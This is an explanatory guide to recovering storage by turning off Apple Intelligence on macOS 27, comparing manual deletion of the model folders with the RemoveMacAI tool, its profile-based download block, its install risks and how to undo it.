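MacPaw lists Writing Assistance among the capabilities an owner can block there. Apple notes that the options vary by Siri version, so someone who has already switched to Siri Classic may see fewer options.

Some features may remain even after all of this. Apple's list of switches does not include the name suggestions in Finder, typed event descriptions in Calendar or the new editing tools in Photos. A Screen Time restriction may cover some of them, but Apple does not say which.

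### What Apple says about the files

Apple's instructions for turning features off do not mention the models. Its requirements page links to general advice on freeing storage but doesn't explain how to delete them. In *Can you delete Apple Intelligence data on Mac to free up storage?*, a guide on CleanMyMac's website, Burke noticed the same gap and told readers to compare the Storage window before and after turning the features off.

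The evidence that the models stay on the drive therefore comes from journalists. AppleInsider reported it in September, and Burke cites Cult of Mac for the same finding. MacPaw suggests using CleanMyMac to find other large files and make room that way. That may be enough for someone who has large files they no longer need, but it doesn't remove the models.

### How well the old switch worked

Macs running macOS 15 or 26 have a single switch for Apple Intelligence. Turning it off was supposed to remove the models as well, but a 2025 Apple support page said only that they "may be removed".

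By contrast, Cuevas promised a saving of 7 GB in *Recover 7GB of iPhone, iPad, & Mac Storage by Disabling Apple Intelligence*. Cuevas probably didn't measure this, since 7 GB was Apple's stated storage requirement at the time and the article credited the tip to MacRumors and Apple's support page.

Mac owners reported mixed results from turning off Apple Intelligence. On the MacRumors forum, maxoakland asked how to delete about 4 GB of Apple Intelligence files. Another user replied that turning the feature off and waiting a short while had cleared about 5 GB, and that Finder seemed to show the extra free space too. maxoakland tried this, but the Storage window still listed the files.

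A slow clean-up could explain some of the failures, but probably not all of them. The MacBook Pro owner in *Apple Intelligence taking up storage space, even when it's turned off* found 12.5 GB in use with the switch off. Sixteen days later, after installing macOS 15.5, which requires a restart, the owner reported the same figure.

The Storage window may have been wrong on some Macs. One MacRumors forum user had left Apple Intelligence on because turning it off made the window miscalculate. An owner who looked only there could have recovered the space without knowing it.

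Replies on Apple's own forum disagreed about whether the models could be removed. When chdsl (2025) asked for help with a Mac mini in *How do I remove Apple Intelligence permanently from macOS?*, one person replied that turning the feature off would probably reduce the space used, but that how long this would take was "anyone's guess". The person who replied also suggested starting the Mac in Safe Mode, which loads only essential software, in case that sped things up. In January 2026, Natkiwi (2026) was told in *Free up Apple Intelligence space on Mac and iPhone* that there was "no known method to remove it." That was too pessimistic, since turning the feature off had worked for at least some people.

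### Where the model folders are

The models are in `/System/Library/AssetsV2`, the folder where the asset service keeps what it downloads. Two folders inside it matter most:

- `com_apple_MobileAsset_UAF_FM_GenerativeModels`, which the file listing in *Can I delete two cryptex files associated with Apple Intelligence* suggests holds the language model
- `com_apple_MobileAsset_UAF_FM_Visual`, which holds the image model

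Deleting the whole AssetsV2 folder to remove the models is a bad idea, because macOS keeps other files there too. One forum user found 12.9 GB in the folder on an Intel Mac, which cannot run Apple Intelligence. Another user's folder held languages downloaded for offline translation.

The location looks alarming because the path begins with "System". In a MacRumors thread that Altis started in 2025, users disagreed about whether deleting the files would change the sealed part of macOS. One pointed out that macOS could not keep writing to the folder if it were on the read-only system volume, and described a test. In recovery mode, the owner lists the contents of AssetsV2, disconnects the Data volume, where macOS keeps everything that can change, and lists the contents again. According to this user, the files are on the Data volume, and the confusion arises because macOS shows both volumes as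 one set of folders. Deleting the models therefore leaves the sealed system intact, although SIP still protects the folder in everyday use.

### Deleting the folders by hand

AppleInsider's September 2026 guide is the one to follow on macOS 27, because its writers tested the method on that system. Many older guides are for macOS 15. TechIssuesToday's guide, for example, starts with the single switch, which no longer exists. It also uses Command-R at startup to open recovery mode, which works only on Intel Macs.

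The older guide is still useful for understanding the procedure. With a backup added at the start, as MacDailyNews advised, it has six steps:

1. Back up the Mac. The deletion command bypasses the Trash, so a backup is the only dependable way to recover a file deleted by mistake.
2. Restart into recovery mode, a small separate system for repairs. On a Mac with an Apple chip, the owner shuts down, holds the power button until the startup options appear, and chooses Options. This step is harmless in itself.
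3. Open Terminal from the Utilities menu and turn off SIP with `csrutil disable`, so that macOS no longer blocks changes to protected folders. Until the owner turns it on again, malicious software can also change files that SIP would have protected.
4. Return to recovery mode and use Disk Utility to mount the Data volume. The deletion command cannot reach the models until this volume is available.
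5. Delete the GenerativeModels folder with the `rm` command. This is the most dangerous step, because a shortened path or a misplaced space could delete something else entirely.
6. Turn SIP back on with `csrutil enable` and restart. An owner who forgets this leaves the Mac less secure from then on.

The deletion command can also fail silently. TechIssuesToday's version includes an option that suppresses the error message when a folder does not exist. Its path starts with `/Volumes/Data`, while commands in Altis's thread start with `/Volumes/Macintosh HD`. The right one depends on how the Mac names its volumes. Someone who copies the wrong path would see no error and might assume the models were gone.

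Turning off SIP may not be necessary. A user in Altis's thread posted separate commands for Macs with SIP on, to be used in recovery mode, when the Mac's normal system isn't running. MacDailyNews also described AppleInsider's deletion as done in recovery mode and didn't mention SIP. If the deletion works with SIP on, the owner avoids two of the six steps and the main security risk.

AppleInsider's test Mac started normally afterwards. The Storage window still listed 3 GB for Apple Intelligence. Part of that could be the Visual folder, since the test was meant to delete only the main generative-models folder. A reader of TechIssuesToday's guide had asked in March 2025 why it didn't include the Visual folder too.

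### Why the models came back

If the owner only deletes the folder containing the models, the asset service finds them missing and downloads them again, because deleting a folder does not register with macOS that the owner no longer wants its contents.

Apple Intelligence took up 9.27 GB on Altis's 256 GB Mac even though it was turned off. Deleting the files from recovery mode reduced this to zero, but the download started again "within minutes." In maxoakland's thread, the owner of an M4 Mac mini with macOS 15.2 also reported that the download began again at the next startup. A reader who followed TechIssuesToday's steps in January 2025 saw the folder grow from 45 KB to about 860 MB and concluded that deletion only slowed the download.

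One user in Altis's thread moved everything in AssetsV2 to the Trash and had to restart the Mac before emptying it. When the files began to return, the user set the folder to read-only in Finder, but this made no difference. The user then kept a shortcut to the folder to delete new files as they appeared. Someone in the thread gave up, comparing the effort to whack-a-mole.

Another suggestion was to lock the empty folders with `chflags schg`, which marks a file or folder as unchangeable. This is stronger than Finder's read-only setting and might have worked. But the person who posted the commands did not have Apple Intelligence on their own Mac, and one of the folder names ended in "General" where other sources have "GenerativeModels", so the commands would probably have missed the main folder. The owner would also have to unlock the folder before macOS could put the models back.

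Some users recommended going back to macOS 15.1. The M4 Mac mini owner had noticed that the download began only after the update to 15.2, so downgrading may well have prevented it. Staying on 15.1 would also mean missing every later security update, which is a lot to give up for 5 or 10 GB.

Manual deletion is no more likely to last on macOS 27. The models Altis deleted returned even with the old switch off, and macOS 27 has no such switch. MacDailyNews warned that the system can try to reinstall the models, and Burke advised readers to watch their storage after major updates for the same reason. Each new download can be as large as the first, so someone on a slow or metered connection could end up worse off.

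### The three methods compared

MacDailyNews called AppleInsider's method "currently the only practical way" to recover most of the space. RemoveMacAI appeared about ten days later, and the table compares it with the two manual methods. The space figures come from different Macs, so they do not show that manual deletion frees more.

| | Apple's settings | Manual deletion | RemoveMacAI |
|---|---|---|---|
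| Features off | Only those with a switch or a Screen Time restriction | Those that need the deleted models, until the models return | Nearly all, unless the owner chooses to keep some |
| Space freed | None | About 14 GB in AppleInsider's test | About 12 GB |
| SIP untouched | Yes | No in TechIssuesToday's guide, though deletion from recovery mode may not require turning it off | Yes |
| Models stay away | No, they never leave the drive | Often not; in one 2025 case they began returning within minutes | Yes, as long as the block on downloads works |
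| Ease of undoing | Easy, but the owner has to reverse each setting separately | Usually nothing to do, because macOS downloads the models again | One command restores the settings, and macOS downloads the models when a feature needs them |

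## How RemoveMacAI deletes the models and blocks their return

Models deleted by hand tend to come back because the asset service downloads them again. RemoveMacAI uses that same service to delete the models and then blocks the new download. *Mandatory Apple Intelligence* quotes the project's README, the introductory file on its GitHub page, which describes three parts:

- A configuration profile turns the features off.
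- The asset service removes the models.
- The same profile redirects later downloads of those models to a closed port on the Mac, where they fail.

Zorz reports that the tool shows which features are on, asks the owner to confirm, and opens System Settings so that the owner can approve the profile. According to ifun.de, the tool deletes the models after this step. This order is sensible because macOS could otherwise replace the models before the block was in place.

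RemoveMacAI does not have to keep running afterwards. Antipov (2026) reported in *Apple забрала у macOS кнопку «выключить ИИ»* that the installation script runs the program from a temporary folder and then deletes it. The profile remains and keeps both the restrictions and the block in force.

### Turning the features off

A restriction key has a name and a value. Most of Apple's keys for AI features begin with "allow", so a profile that sets `allowGenmoji` to false turns Genmoji off. The table lists the main keys in Apple's developer documentation. Most of them date from macOS 15, when Apple Intelligence was new.

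| Restriction key | What it turns off when set to false |
|---|---|
| `allowGenmoji` | Genmoji |
| `allowImagePlayground` | Image Playground |
| `allowWritingTools` | Writing Tools |
| `allowExternalIntelligenceIntegrations` | Outside services such as ChatGPT |
| `allowMailSummary` | Email summaries that the user asks for |
| `allowMailSmartReplies` | Smart replies in Mail |
| `allowSafariSummary` | Summaries of web pages in Safari |

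RemoveMacAI's profile probably contains all of these, since the features match the list of what the tool turns off.

Organisations use the same controls. In Apple Business, Apple's service for managing company devices, an administrator creates an "Apple Intelligence & Siri" configuration and chooses from options such as "Allow Genmoji", according to Apple. Companies that sell device-management software have their own methods. ManageEngine's *Managing Restrictions for Apple Intelligence, iOS/iPadOS 18 and macOS 15 Features* provides a ready-made settings file that covers Image Playground, Writing Tools, Genmoji and the ChatGPT extension. Jamf Now, one of Jamf's management services, has no built-in option, and Jamf tells customers to build a profile with iMazing Profile Editor or Apple's Configurator.

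Without RemoveMacAI, a patient Mac owner could write a profile using the same editors. The profile would turn off the features that have keys, but the models would stay on the drive.

The keys do not cover everything. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, Apple's product manager promised administrators more controls for Siri AI and Visual Intelligence, and suggested using Apple's existing management tools to restrict access to whole apps. That helps with a separate app such as Image Playground, but not with a feature like Writing Tools, which appears inside other apps.

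Where Apple provides no key, RemoveMacAI's profile fixes the value of an ordinary setting that the owner would normally change in System Settings or in an app. macOS then ignores any attempt to change it. Email summaries may need both methods, because `allowMailSummary` covers only the summaries a user asks for, and the automatic ones in the message list need a separate setting.

### Whether the keys work on a private Mac

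Most of the instructions for these keys are written for Macs that an organisation manages through a server. RemoveMacAI's users install the profile by hand, and macOS sometimes treats a profile installed this way differently from one installed by a server.

People can install profiles themselves, and Apple's *Change Device Management settings on Mac* explains how to add, view and delete them under General in System Settings. But macOS can accept a profile and still ignore some of its settings. Apple reserves certain settings for supervised devices, over which an organisation has extra control. For example, Apple describes a new macOS 27 key for managing apps' access to private data as a feature for supervised devices.

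Apple has not published a simple list of the Apple Intelligence keys that macOS 27 applies from a hand-installed profile, and nobody appears to have tested them one by one. RemoveMacAI could hardly do what its users expect if macOS ignored all of the keys, but if macOS ignored only one or two, the tool could still work reasonably well and the owner might not notice.

An ignored key would make little difference for a feature that runs entirely on the Mac once its model is gone. Clean Up in Photos, for instance, should fail without its model whatever the profile contains. The keys matter much more for the ChatGPT extension and the parts of Siri AI that run on Apple's servers, because deleting files from the Mac does not stop servers from responding to requests. Someone who installs RemoveMacAI mainly for privacy should therefore check that both are off.

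### Deleting the models with SIP on

SIP allows or blocks a change depending on which program makes it. macOS refuses an administrator's deletion command in Terminal because the model folders are in a protected location, but certain Apple programs can change those folders. The asset service must be one of them, since it installs new models and removes old ones on Macs with SIP on.

RemoveMacAI takes advantage of that permission:

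1. The tool identifies the downloaded models behind the features that the owner wants to remove.
2. It asks the asset service to remove those models.
3. The asset service deletes the files, much as it would delete an outdated model after an update.

Apple's own service, rather than RemoveMacAI, deletes the models from `/System/Library/AssetsV2`. This is what "directly" means in the README's statement that "no files under `/System` are modified directly".

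This route should also keep the asset service's records more accurate than manual deletion does, because the service can update its own list of what is installed.

According to ifun.de, the tool removes the models for:

- Apple's Foundation Models, which include the on-device language model
- image generation
- Genmoji
- spatial photos
- Clean Up in Photos
- code completion in Xcode

Because these are separate downloads, the tool can leave some of them in place for an owner who wants to keep particular features.

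### Does the tool switch off the asset service?

A widely read MacRumors article, reproduced on Slashdot, says RemoveMacAI uses a profile to "switch off Apple's own asset management service and remove the models." According to the README, however, the asset service itself removes the models. Zorz, ifun.de and Antipov agree with the README, but they probably relied on it, so they add little independent evidence.

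The README is almost certainly right. omlahore wrote the tool, and the MacRumors version is hard to reconcile with the rest of the same article, which describes how the Mac redirects attempts to download the models. A service that was switched off would not attempt any downloads.

MacRumors, whose source was a Reddit post by omlahore, may have combined two separate steps: turning the features off with a profile and removing the models through the asset service.

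The mistake matters to anyone deciding whether the tool is safe, because the asset service also handles downloads unrelated to AI. The Eclectic Light Company's *mobileassetd*, a collection of articles named after the program that runs the service, lists a March 2026 explanation of how macOS 26 checks mobile asset catalogues before it downloads a system update. If macOS 27 works similarly, switching off the whole service could stop the Mac from getting security fixes.

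### Following one model from request to failure

Removing a model through the asset service would probably not keep it off the Mac, since TechSpot reported that models download again during updates.

RemoveMacAI therefore changes where macOS looks for the models. A Mac can make a network connection to itself using the address localhost. Each connection also needs a port, a number that directs it to a particular program. If no program is listening on a port, the port is closed and macOS refuses the connection.

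The language model shows how the block works:

1. A system update, or an app that needs the model, prompts macOS to get it.
2. The asset service finds no copy on the drive and looks up the download address for this type of model.
3. On an ordinary Mac, that address leads to one of Apple's servers. Here, the profile supplies an address on the Mac itself, with a closed port.
4. The asset service tries to connect. No program is listening, so macOS refuses the connection at once.
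5. The download fails before any of the model has arrived. If the asset service tries again later, the same thing happens.

Each type of model seems to have a separate address. The README describes a redirect for "each removed model", and it is hard to see how the tool could otherwise block only some of the models.

The redirect keeps the model from downloading, and the attempt may fail before the asset service has found a file to download. The service checks a catalogue of available versions before it downloads a system update. If it does the same for AI models, and the redirect also covers the catalogue, the service would not detect that a new version exists.

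A closed local port has some advantages over a made-up web address. The request never leaves the Mac, so it uses no internet data and no outside company receives it. It also fails immediately, whereas a connection to an unresponsive server can take a long time to fail. Even if another program started using that port, it would not have Apple's model to send, so the download would still fail.

Papp (2026) describes the redirect the same way in *One-stop Tool Shows Apple Intelligence The Door* and praises the tool for showing each change before making it. This is useful because a blocked download is otherwise easy to forget.

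### Why other downloads should still work

The redirect applies only to the models RemoveMacAI has removed. Everything else the asset service handles, such as dictation models and offline translation languages, keeps its normal download address, as do macOS updates.

An owner could instead use a firewall to block the Apple server that provides the models, but this would also block anything else on that server. The Mac might then miss updates that the owner wants.

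The separation depends on how Apple groups its files. If Apple put a model for a useful non-AI feature into the same download as one of the removed models, the block would stop both. No one has reported this happening. It would most likely affect a feature that uses a language or image model in the background but that Apple does not present as AI.

The block also has to match the owner's choices. Someone who keeps Writing Tools needs the language model, so the profile must allow that download even if it blocks the one for Genmoji. That model can therefore still receive updates and may grow.

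### What Apple could change

All three parts of the method depend on current macOS behavior. The table shows which behavior each part needs and what would happen if Apple changed it.

| Part | What it needs from macOS | Change that would break it | Effect on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning features off | macOS obeys a hand-installed profile | Apple limits the keys to managed Macs | Features could become available again |
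| Deleting the models | The asset service accepts the tool's request | Apple limits such requests to its own programs | Models still on the drive would stay there |
| Blocking downloads | The asset service uses the address in the profile | Apple ignores that address or renames a type of model | Models could return and take up space |

The restriction keys are the safest part because schools and companies depend on them, and Apple would annoy important customers by removing them without a replacement. But Apple does revise its management system. In macOS 27, it deprecated an older type of profile that controlled which apps could open, which means the profile still exists but Apple advises against using it and may remove it later. Apple could eventually deprecate the Apple Intelligence keys too, and replace them with something that works only on managed Macs.

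Deletion is less certain to keep working, because Apple does not offer the asset service to outside developers and can change it without warning. But deletion only has to work when the owner runs RemoveMacAI. If Apple blocked this method a month later, that alone would not bring back the models already deleted.

The block is the most vulnerable part because it has to work every time macOS looks for a model. A macOS update could bypass it even if Apple weren't targeting the tool. For example, if a later version added a model for editing video, the existing profile would have no redirect for that type of model, and macOS could download it normally. Apple could also include a model in the system update itself, leaving no separate download to block.

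Press reports differ on how long the block lasts. ifun.de cites the project's description, which says the block survives system updates, and TechSpot also wrote that it stops future updates from bringing the models back. Papp thinks a future macOS update will "probably" interfere with RemoveMacAI, because a similar tool for Windows 11 needs constant updates to keep working.

Both views could be correct. A profile can remain on the Mac through an update, and its redirects will keep working as long as macOS reads them the same way. This does not protect against a new model or a redesigned asset service. The comparison with Windows is also limited because Apple and Microsoft build and update their systems differently. RemoveMacAI uses Apple's own service to delete the files and does not modify the protected system, so an update has fewer altered parts to repair or overwrite.

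The tool may need updates to keep up with macOS. Antipov reported that omlahore had tested it on macOS 27.0 and specified version 0.2.3 or later for macOS 27.0.1, a minor update. Antipov did not explain what, if anything, had stopped working.

That article appeared on 7 October and may be out of date, so owners should check the project's page for the version that matches their system. The profile cannot update itself. If omlahore adds a redirect for a new model, the owner has to run the newer version of RemoveMacAI to get it. Until then, the old profile blocks only the downloads it already lists.

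## Running the tool, checking the result and undoing it

RemoveMacAI needs macOS 27, which runs only on Macs with an Apple chip, so the owner only has to check the system version under "About This Mac" in the Apple menu. Later releases of macOS may need a newer version of RemoveMacAI.

Anyone whose Mac belongs to an employer or a school should ask before running the tool. The organisation may already have installed its own profile and may not want another from an outside source.

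The next step is to back up the owner's documents, in case the script does something unexpected. The models don't need a backup because macOS can download them again. It also helps to write down the Apple Intelligence figure in the Storage window and the drive's free space, and to try one or two of the features that the tool will turn off. If Writing Tools never worked on this Mac, finding them missing afterwards won't show that the removal succeeded.

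### Running a script straight from the internet

The project's one-line installer has three parts:

- `curl -fsSL` downloads a file without showing its progress.
- The web address that follows points to `install.sh`, a script in the project's GitHub repository.
- `| bash` passes the script to the program that runs Terminal commands.

The owner doesn't see the script before it runs. It has the owner's permissions, so it could read, change or delete many of their files, although macOS may ask before letting it into folders such as Documents. If the owner enters an administrator password when prompted, the script can also change settings for everyone who uses the Mac. SIP would still protect the system files, but not personal files such as photos.

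macOS also checks such a script less closely than an ordinary download. When a browser downloads an app, it marks the file, and macOS examines the app when the owner first opens it. `curl` doesn't add this mark, so the script skips the check.

The installer's address includes the word `main`, which refers to the current version of the project's code, so someone who pastes the same line in October and again in December may run two different scripts. If an attacker took over omlahore's GitHub account and changed the script, everyone who pasted the line afterwards would run the attacker's version. Many respected projects offer the same kind of installer, so this weakness in the method is no reason to suspect omlahore.

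It is safer to copy the command from the project's own page. Criminals have used fake download pages to get Mac users to paste harmful commands, and an address that differs by one letter is easy to miss.

A more careful owner can read `install.sh` on GitHub first. TechSpot reported that the script installs and starts a separate program, so reading the script covers only part of what will run. If that program is precompiled, the owner also has to trust that omlahore built it from the code on GitHub.

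### Approving a stranger's profile

The approval step in System Settings is a good opportunity to look at what RemoveMacAI's profile contains.

A malicious profile could add a certificate that helps a stranger read encrypted web traffic, or send the Mac's connections through someone else's server. RemoveMacAI's profile should contain only restrictions and settings. If it includes a certificate, a VPN, a proxy server or enrolment in remote management, the owner should cancel the installation.

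The genuine profile blocks downloads by giving the asset service an address on the Mac itself, which may appear as `localhost` or `127.0.0.1`. This entry may look odd, but it is expected. An outside address there would be a warning sign.

### What makes the tool safer, and by how much

Three things count in RemoveMacAI's favour, though none of them proves that it is safe.

The code is public under the MIT licence, so anyone can read it before running it, as Zorz pointed out. The licence lets people use, copy and change the code, but it disclaims any warranty, so an owner who loses files has little hope of compensation. The project became popular so quickly that some reader would probably have noticed a crude trick by now, but readers may have missed a subtle flaw.

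The dry run lists the changes without making them, so the owner can learn beforehand that, for instance, text predictions would be lost. It's a poor test of whether the program does only what it lists, because the same program writes the list and makes the changes, and the owner has to run it to see the list.

omlahore also says that the tool makes no network requests and collects no data. Both Zorz and ifun.de passed this on as the developer's claim, without a test of their own. It can apply only to the program once it is on the Mac, since the installer obviously uses the network to fetch it. An owner who wants to check can use a network monitor such as Little Snitch, an app that shows which programs are connecting to what.

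For most people the risk is probably small, comparable to installing any free program by an unfamiliar developer. The profile adds to that risk, though, so someone who keeps client records or medical files on the Mac may reasonably decide that recovering 12 GB isn't worth the risk.

### Three ways to install it

The one-line installer was the quickest way to run RemoveMacAI when it came out. MacTechNews also gives commands for Homebrew, a package manager that installs and updates programs from Terminal. Since 7 October there has also been an app with windows and buttons.

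| | One-line installer | Homebrew | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner does | Pastes one line into Terminal | Types two commands | Downloads and opens an app |
| What stays on the Mac | The profile, but not the program, according to Antipov | The profile and the program | The profile and the app |
| Getting a newer version | Run the line again | Update through Homebrew | Download the newer app |
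| Best for | A single removal | Dry runs and later checks | People who avoid Terminal |

Accounts of the one-line installer differ. ソフトアンテナ's instructions are to paste the line and then type `removemacai` to start the installed program, but Antipov says the script deletes the program after running it. The project's undo command fits Antipov's account better, because it downloads the script again, which would be unnecessary if the program were still there. If an owner types `removemacai` after using the installer and sees "command not found", the script has probably deleted the program.

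Homebrew is the better choice for anyone comfortable with Terminal, mainly because the program stays available to check the result or undo it. Using Homebrew does not make the code more trustworthy, because the package comes from omlahore's own collection, or "tap", rather than the main catalogue that Homebrew's maintainers review. Anyone without Homebrew must install it first, which is a lot of extra software for one clean-up.

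TechRadar's *I tried the new Mac app that helps you ditch Apple Intelligence* described the app as "essentially a wrapper for the command", with a built-in tutorial. Alex Blake, who tested it, wrote that the security risk of entering unknown code in Terminal had put some people off the original version. An owner who uses the app is still running omlahore's code and approving a profile. If macOS warns that it can't verify the app's developer, the owner should take the warning seriously and not simply override it.

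### A run from start to finish

These steps use the Homebrew version, which lets the owner look at everything before changing anything. The command names come from a list in ソフトアンテナ's article, which prints `off` and the option after it as one word, probably because of a formatting error. The commands below include the space.

1. **Install the program.** The command is `brew install omlahore/tap/removemacai`.
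2. **See what is there.** `removemacai status` shows whether each feature is on and how much space the models take on the drive.
3. **Do a dry run.** `removemacai off --dry-run` lists the changes without making any.
4. **Choose what to keep.** `removemacai features` prints the names of the features that the owner can keep. The owner then types `removemacai off --keep` followed by the chosen names. To remove everything, `removemacai` on its own is enough.
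5. **Confirm.** The tool shows the current state and the consequences, then asks whether to turn off Apple Intelligence. Typing "Y" starts the removal. Until then the owner can still back out.
6. **Approve the profile.** System Settings opens, and the owner reviews the profile and installs it. macOS may ask for an administrator password.
7. **Wait for the deletion.** The asset service removes the models, and the owner can run `removemacai status` again to see what is left.

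The `--keep` option preserves features that are on, but it doesn't turn anything on. If email summaries were already off, naming them in the command leaves them off until the owner turns them on.

Someone who removes everything and misses Writing Tools a week later probably can't restore them by running `off --keep`. It is safer to undo the whole removal, check that Writing Tools work, and then run the tool again with Writing Tools on the keep list.

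### Checking that it worked

A successful run has several effects, and the owner can check most of them within a few minutes.

| What to check | Where | What the owner should find |
|---|---|---|
| The profile | System Settings > General > Device Management | RemoveMacAI's profile in the list |
| The features | The Mac's menu bar and any text field | No Siri icon and no Writing Tools |
| The models | `removemacai status` | Little or nothing left, apart from models for features the owner kept |
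| The space | The drive's free space | About 12 GB more than before |
| The block on downloads | `removemacai status`, a few days later | The same result as on the first day |

The first two checks matter most to someone who ran the tool for privacy. They should also try opening Siri AI and the ChatGPT extension, since only the profile keeps those off.

Seeing no new models in the first hour is weak evidence that the block works, because macOS might not have tried to download any yet. Checking after a few days of normal use online is more convincing, and checking after the next system update is better still.

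### How much space people recovered

Blake reported in a 13 October headline that the app freed 12 GB of storage in the hands-on trial, and AppleInsider put the saving at about 13 GB. MacRumors, in the article that Slashdot reproduced, gave roughly 12 GB and added that the amount depends on which models are on the Mac.

Mendes (2026) and the summary of Blake's article differ on whether 12 GB is the least or the most an owner can expect to recover. Mendes, in *This tool frees up Apple Intelligence storage on macOS, but think twice*, described the promised savings as "12GB or more", whereas the summary of Blake's article gave "up to 12GB". Apple's limits suggest that both could be right for different Macs. An older Mac whose models stay within Apple's 8 GB limit cannot free 12 GB, while a newer one with a full 14 GB could free slightly more than 12 GB.

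MacRumors also pointed to users on Reddit and Hacker News whose models had taken up "a lot more space", which they had now reclaimed. The savings they reported may be too high, because the Storage window can overstate the models' size, as it seems to have done when AppleInsider deleted them manually. Someone who checked only the Apple Intelligence line after using RemoveMacAI could honestly report saving much more space than they gained.

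Blake's trial is better evidence than the rest of what the app can do because it was a hands-on test by someone other than the developer, but it is only one test.

### When something goes wrong

**The profile is missing.** If the owner closes System Settings without approving the profile, the features stay on and nothing blocks the downloads. The tool normally deletes the models only after this step, so they may still be on the drive. If they are gone, macOS will probably download them again. Running the tool again should bring back the approval request.

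**The free space hasn't changed.** macOS can take a while to release the space. Time Machine, Apple's backup program, can add to the delay because it keeps local snapshots, which preserve recently deleted files on the Mac's own drive for up to about a day. If a backup ran just before the removal, its snapshot may include the models. Only some displays count this space as available straight away. If `removemacai status` shows no models, the owner can restart the Mac and check again the next day before trying anything else.

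**An app has lost a feature.** An app that uses Apple's language model may keep reporting that the model is still downloading. The owner can confirm the cause by undoing the removal, letting the model download and trying the app again. If the feature returns, the owner has to choose between the feature and the storage space, unless a name on the `removemacai features` list covers the model the app needs.

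**A setting won't change.** The profile locks some ordinary settings, so a switch in Mail or System Settings may appear grey or do nothing. Months later, this is easy to mistake for a fault in macOS, particularly on a family Mac where somebody else ran the tool. Looking under Device Management is a quick way to check for the profile.

### Undoing the removal

The command `removemacai revert` undoes all the changes the tool made. If the tool isn't installed, the owner can run the installer line from the project's page with the ending changed to `| bash -s revert`, which downloads the script and undoes the removal. This method needs an internet connection, and the owner is again trusting whatever version of the script is on GitHub that day.

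According to Zorz, the command restores the previous settings. A feature that the owner had turned off before running RemoveMacAI should therefore stay off. The command doesn't put the models back. macOS downloads them when a feature needs them, so the free space may not fall until the owner next asks for a summary or makes a picture.

The first request may then fail or take a long time. A 12 GB download takes about half an hour at 50 megabits per second, and more than two and a half hours at 10. The Mac also needs enough room for the models, which it may not have if the owner has filled the recovered space with video. Someone who wants Writing Tools for a long flight should undo the removal and try them at home a day or so before leaving.

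Owners can also delete the profile by hand under Device Management, which ifun.de presents as an alternative to the command. This should lift both the restrictions and the block, because the profile enforces them. The command is still the better choice while it works, since it may restore settings that deleting the profile would not change. But owners can still delete the profile by hand if the project disappears from GitHub or a macOS update breaks the command, so those risks are less serious than they first appear.

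omlahore's description of the tool as "fully reversible" is therefore fair as far as settings go. An owner with a slow connection or a full drive will find the models harder to get back.

### After a macOS update

The block is most likely to fail after a system update. On older versions of macOS, people had to turn Apple Intelligence off again after every update, according to AppleInsider's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence*. The old switch only recorded a preference, which an update could reset. RemoveMacAI's block should be more reliable because it uses a profile, which enforces its settings until someone removes it.

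There is little evidence that the block survives updates. The project made that promise on or before 5 October, when Apple had released only one minor update to macOS 27. Articles from the first half of October predate macOS 27.2, which came out on 26 October, according to Mendes's report on that update.

Before a macOS update, the owner can look at the project's page for the latest release and at its list of issues, where users report problems. A few days after the update, it makes sense to check three things:

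1. The profile is still under Device Management.
2. Siri and Writing Tools are still off.
3. `removemacai status` shows no models that the owner meant to remove.

If the models return while the profile is still installed, a newer version of RemoveMacAI may fix the problem. Updating through Homebrew doesn't replace the old profile, so the owner has to run the removal again and should review the new profile too before approving it.
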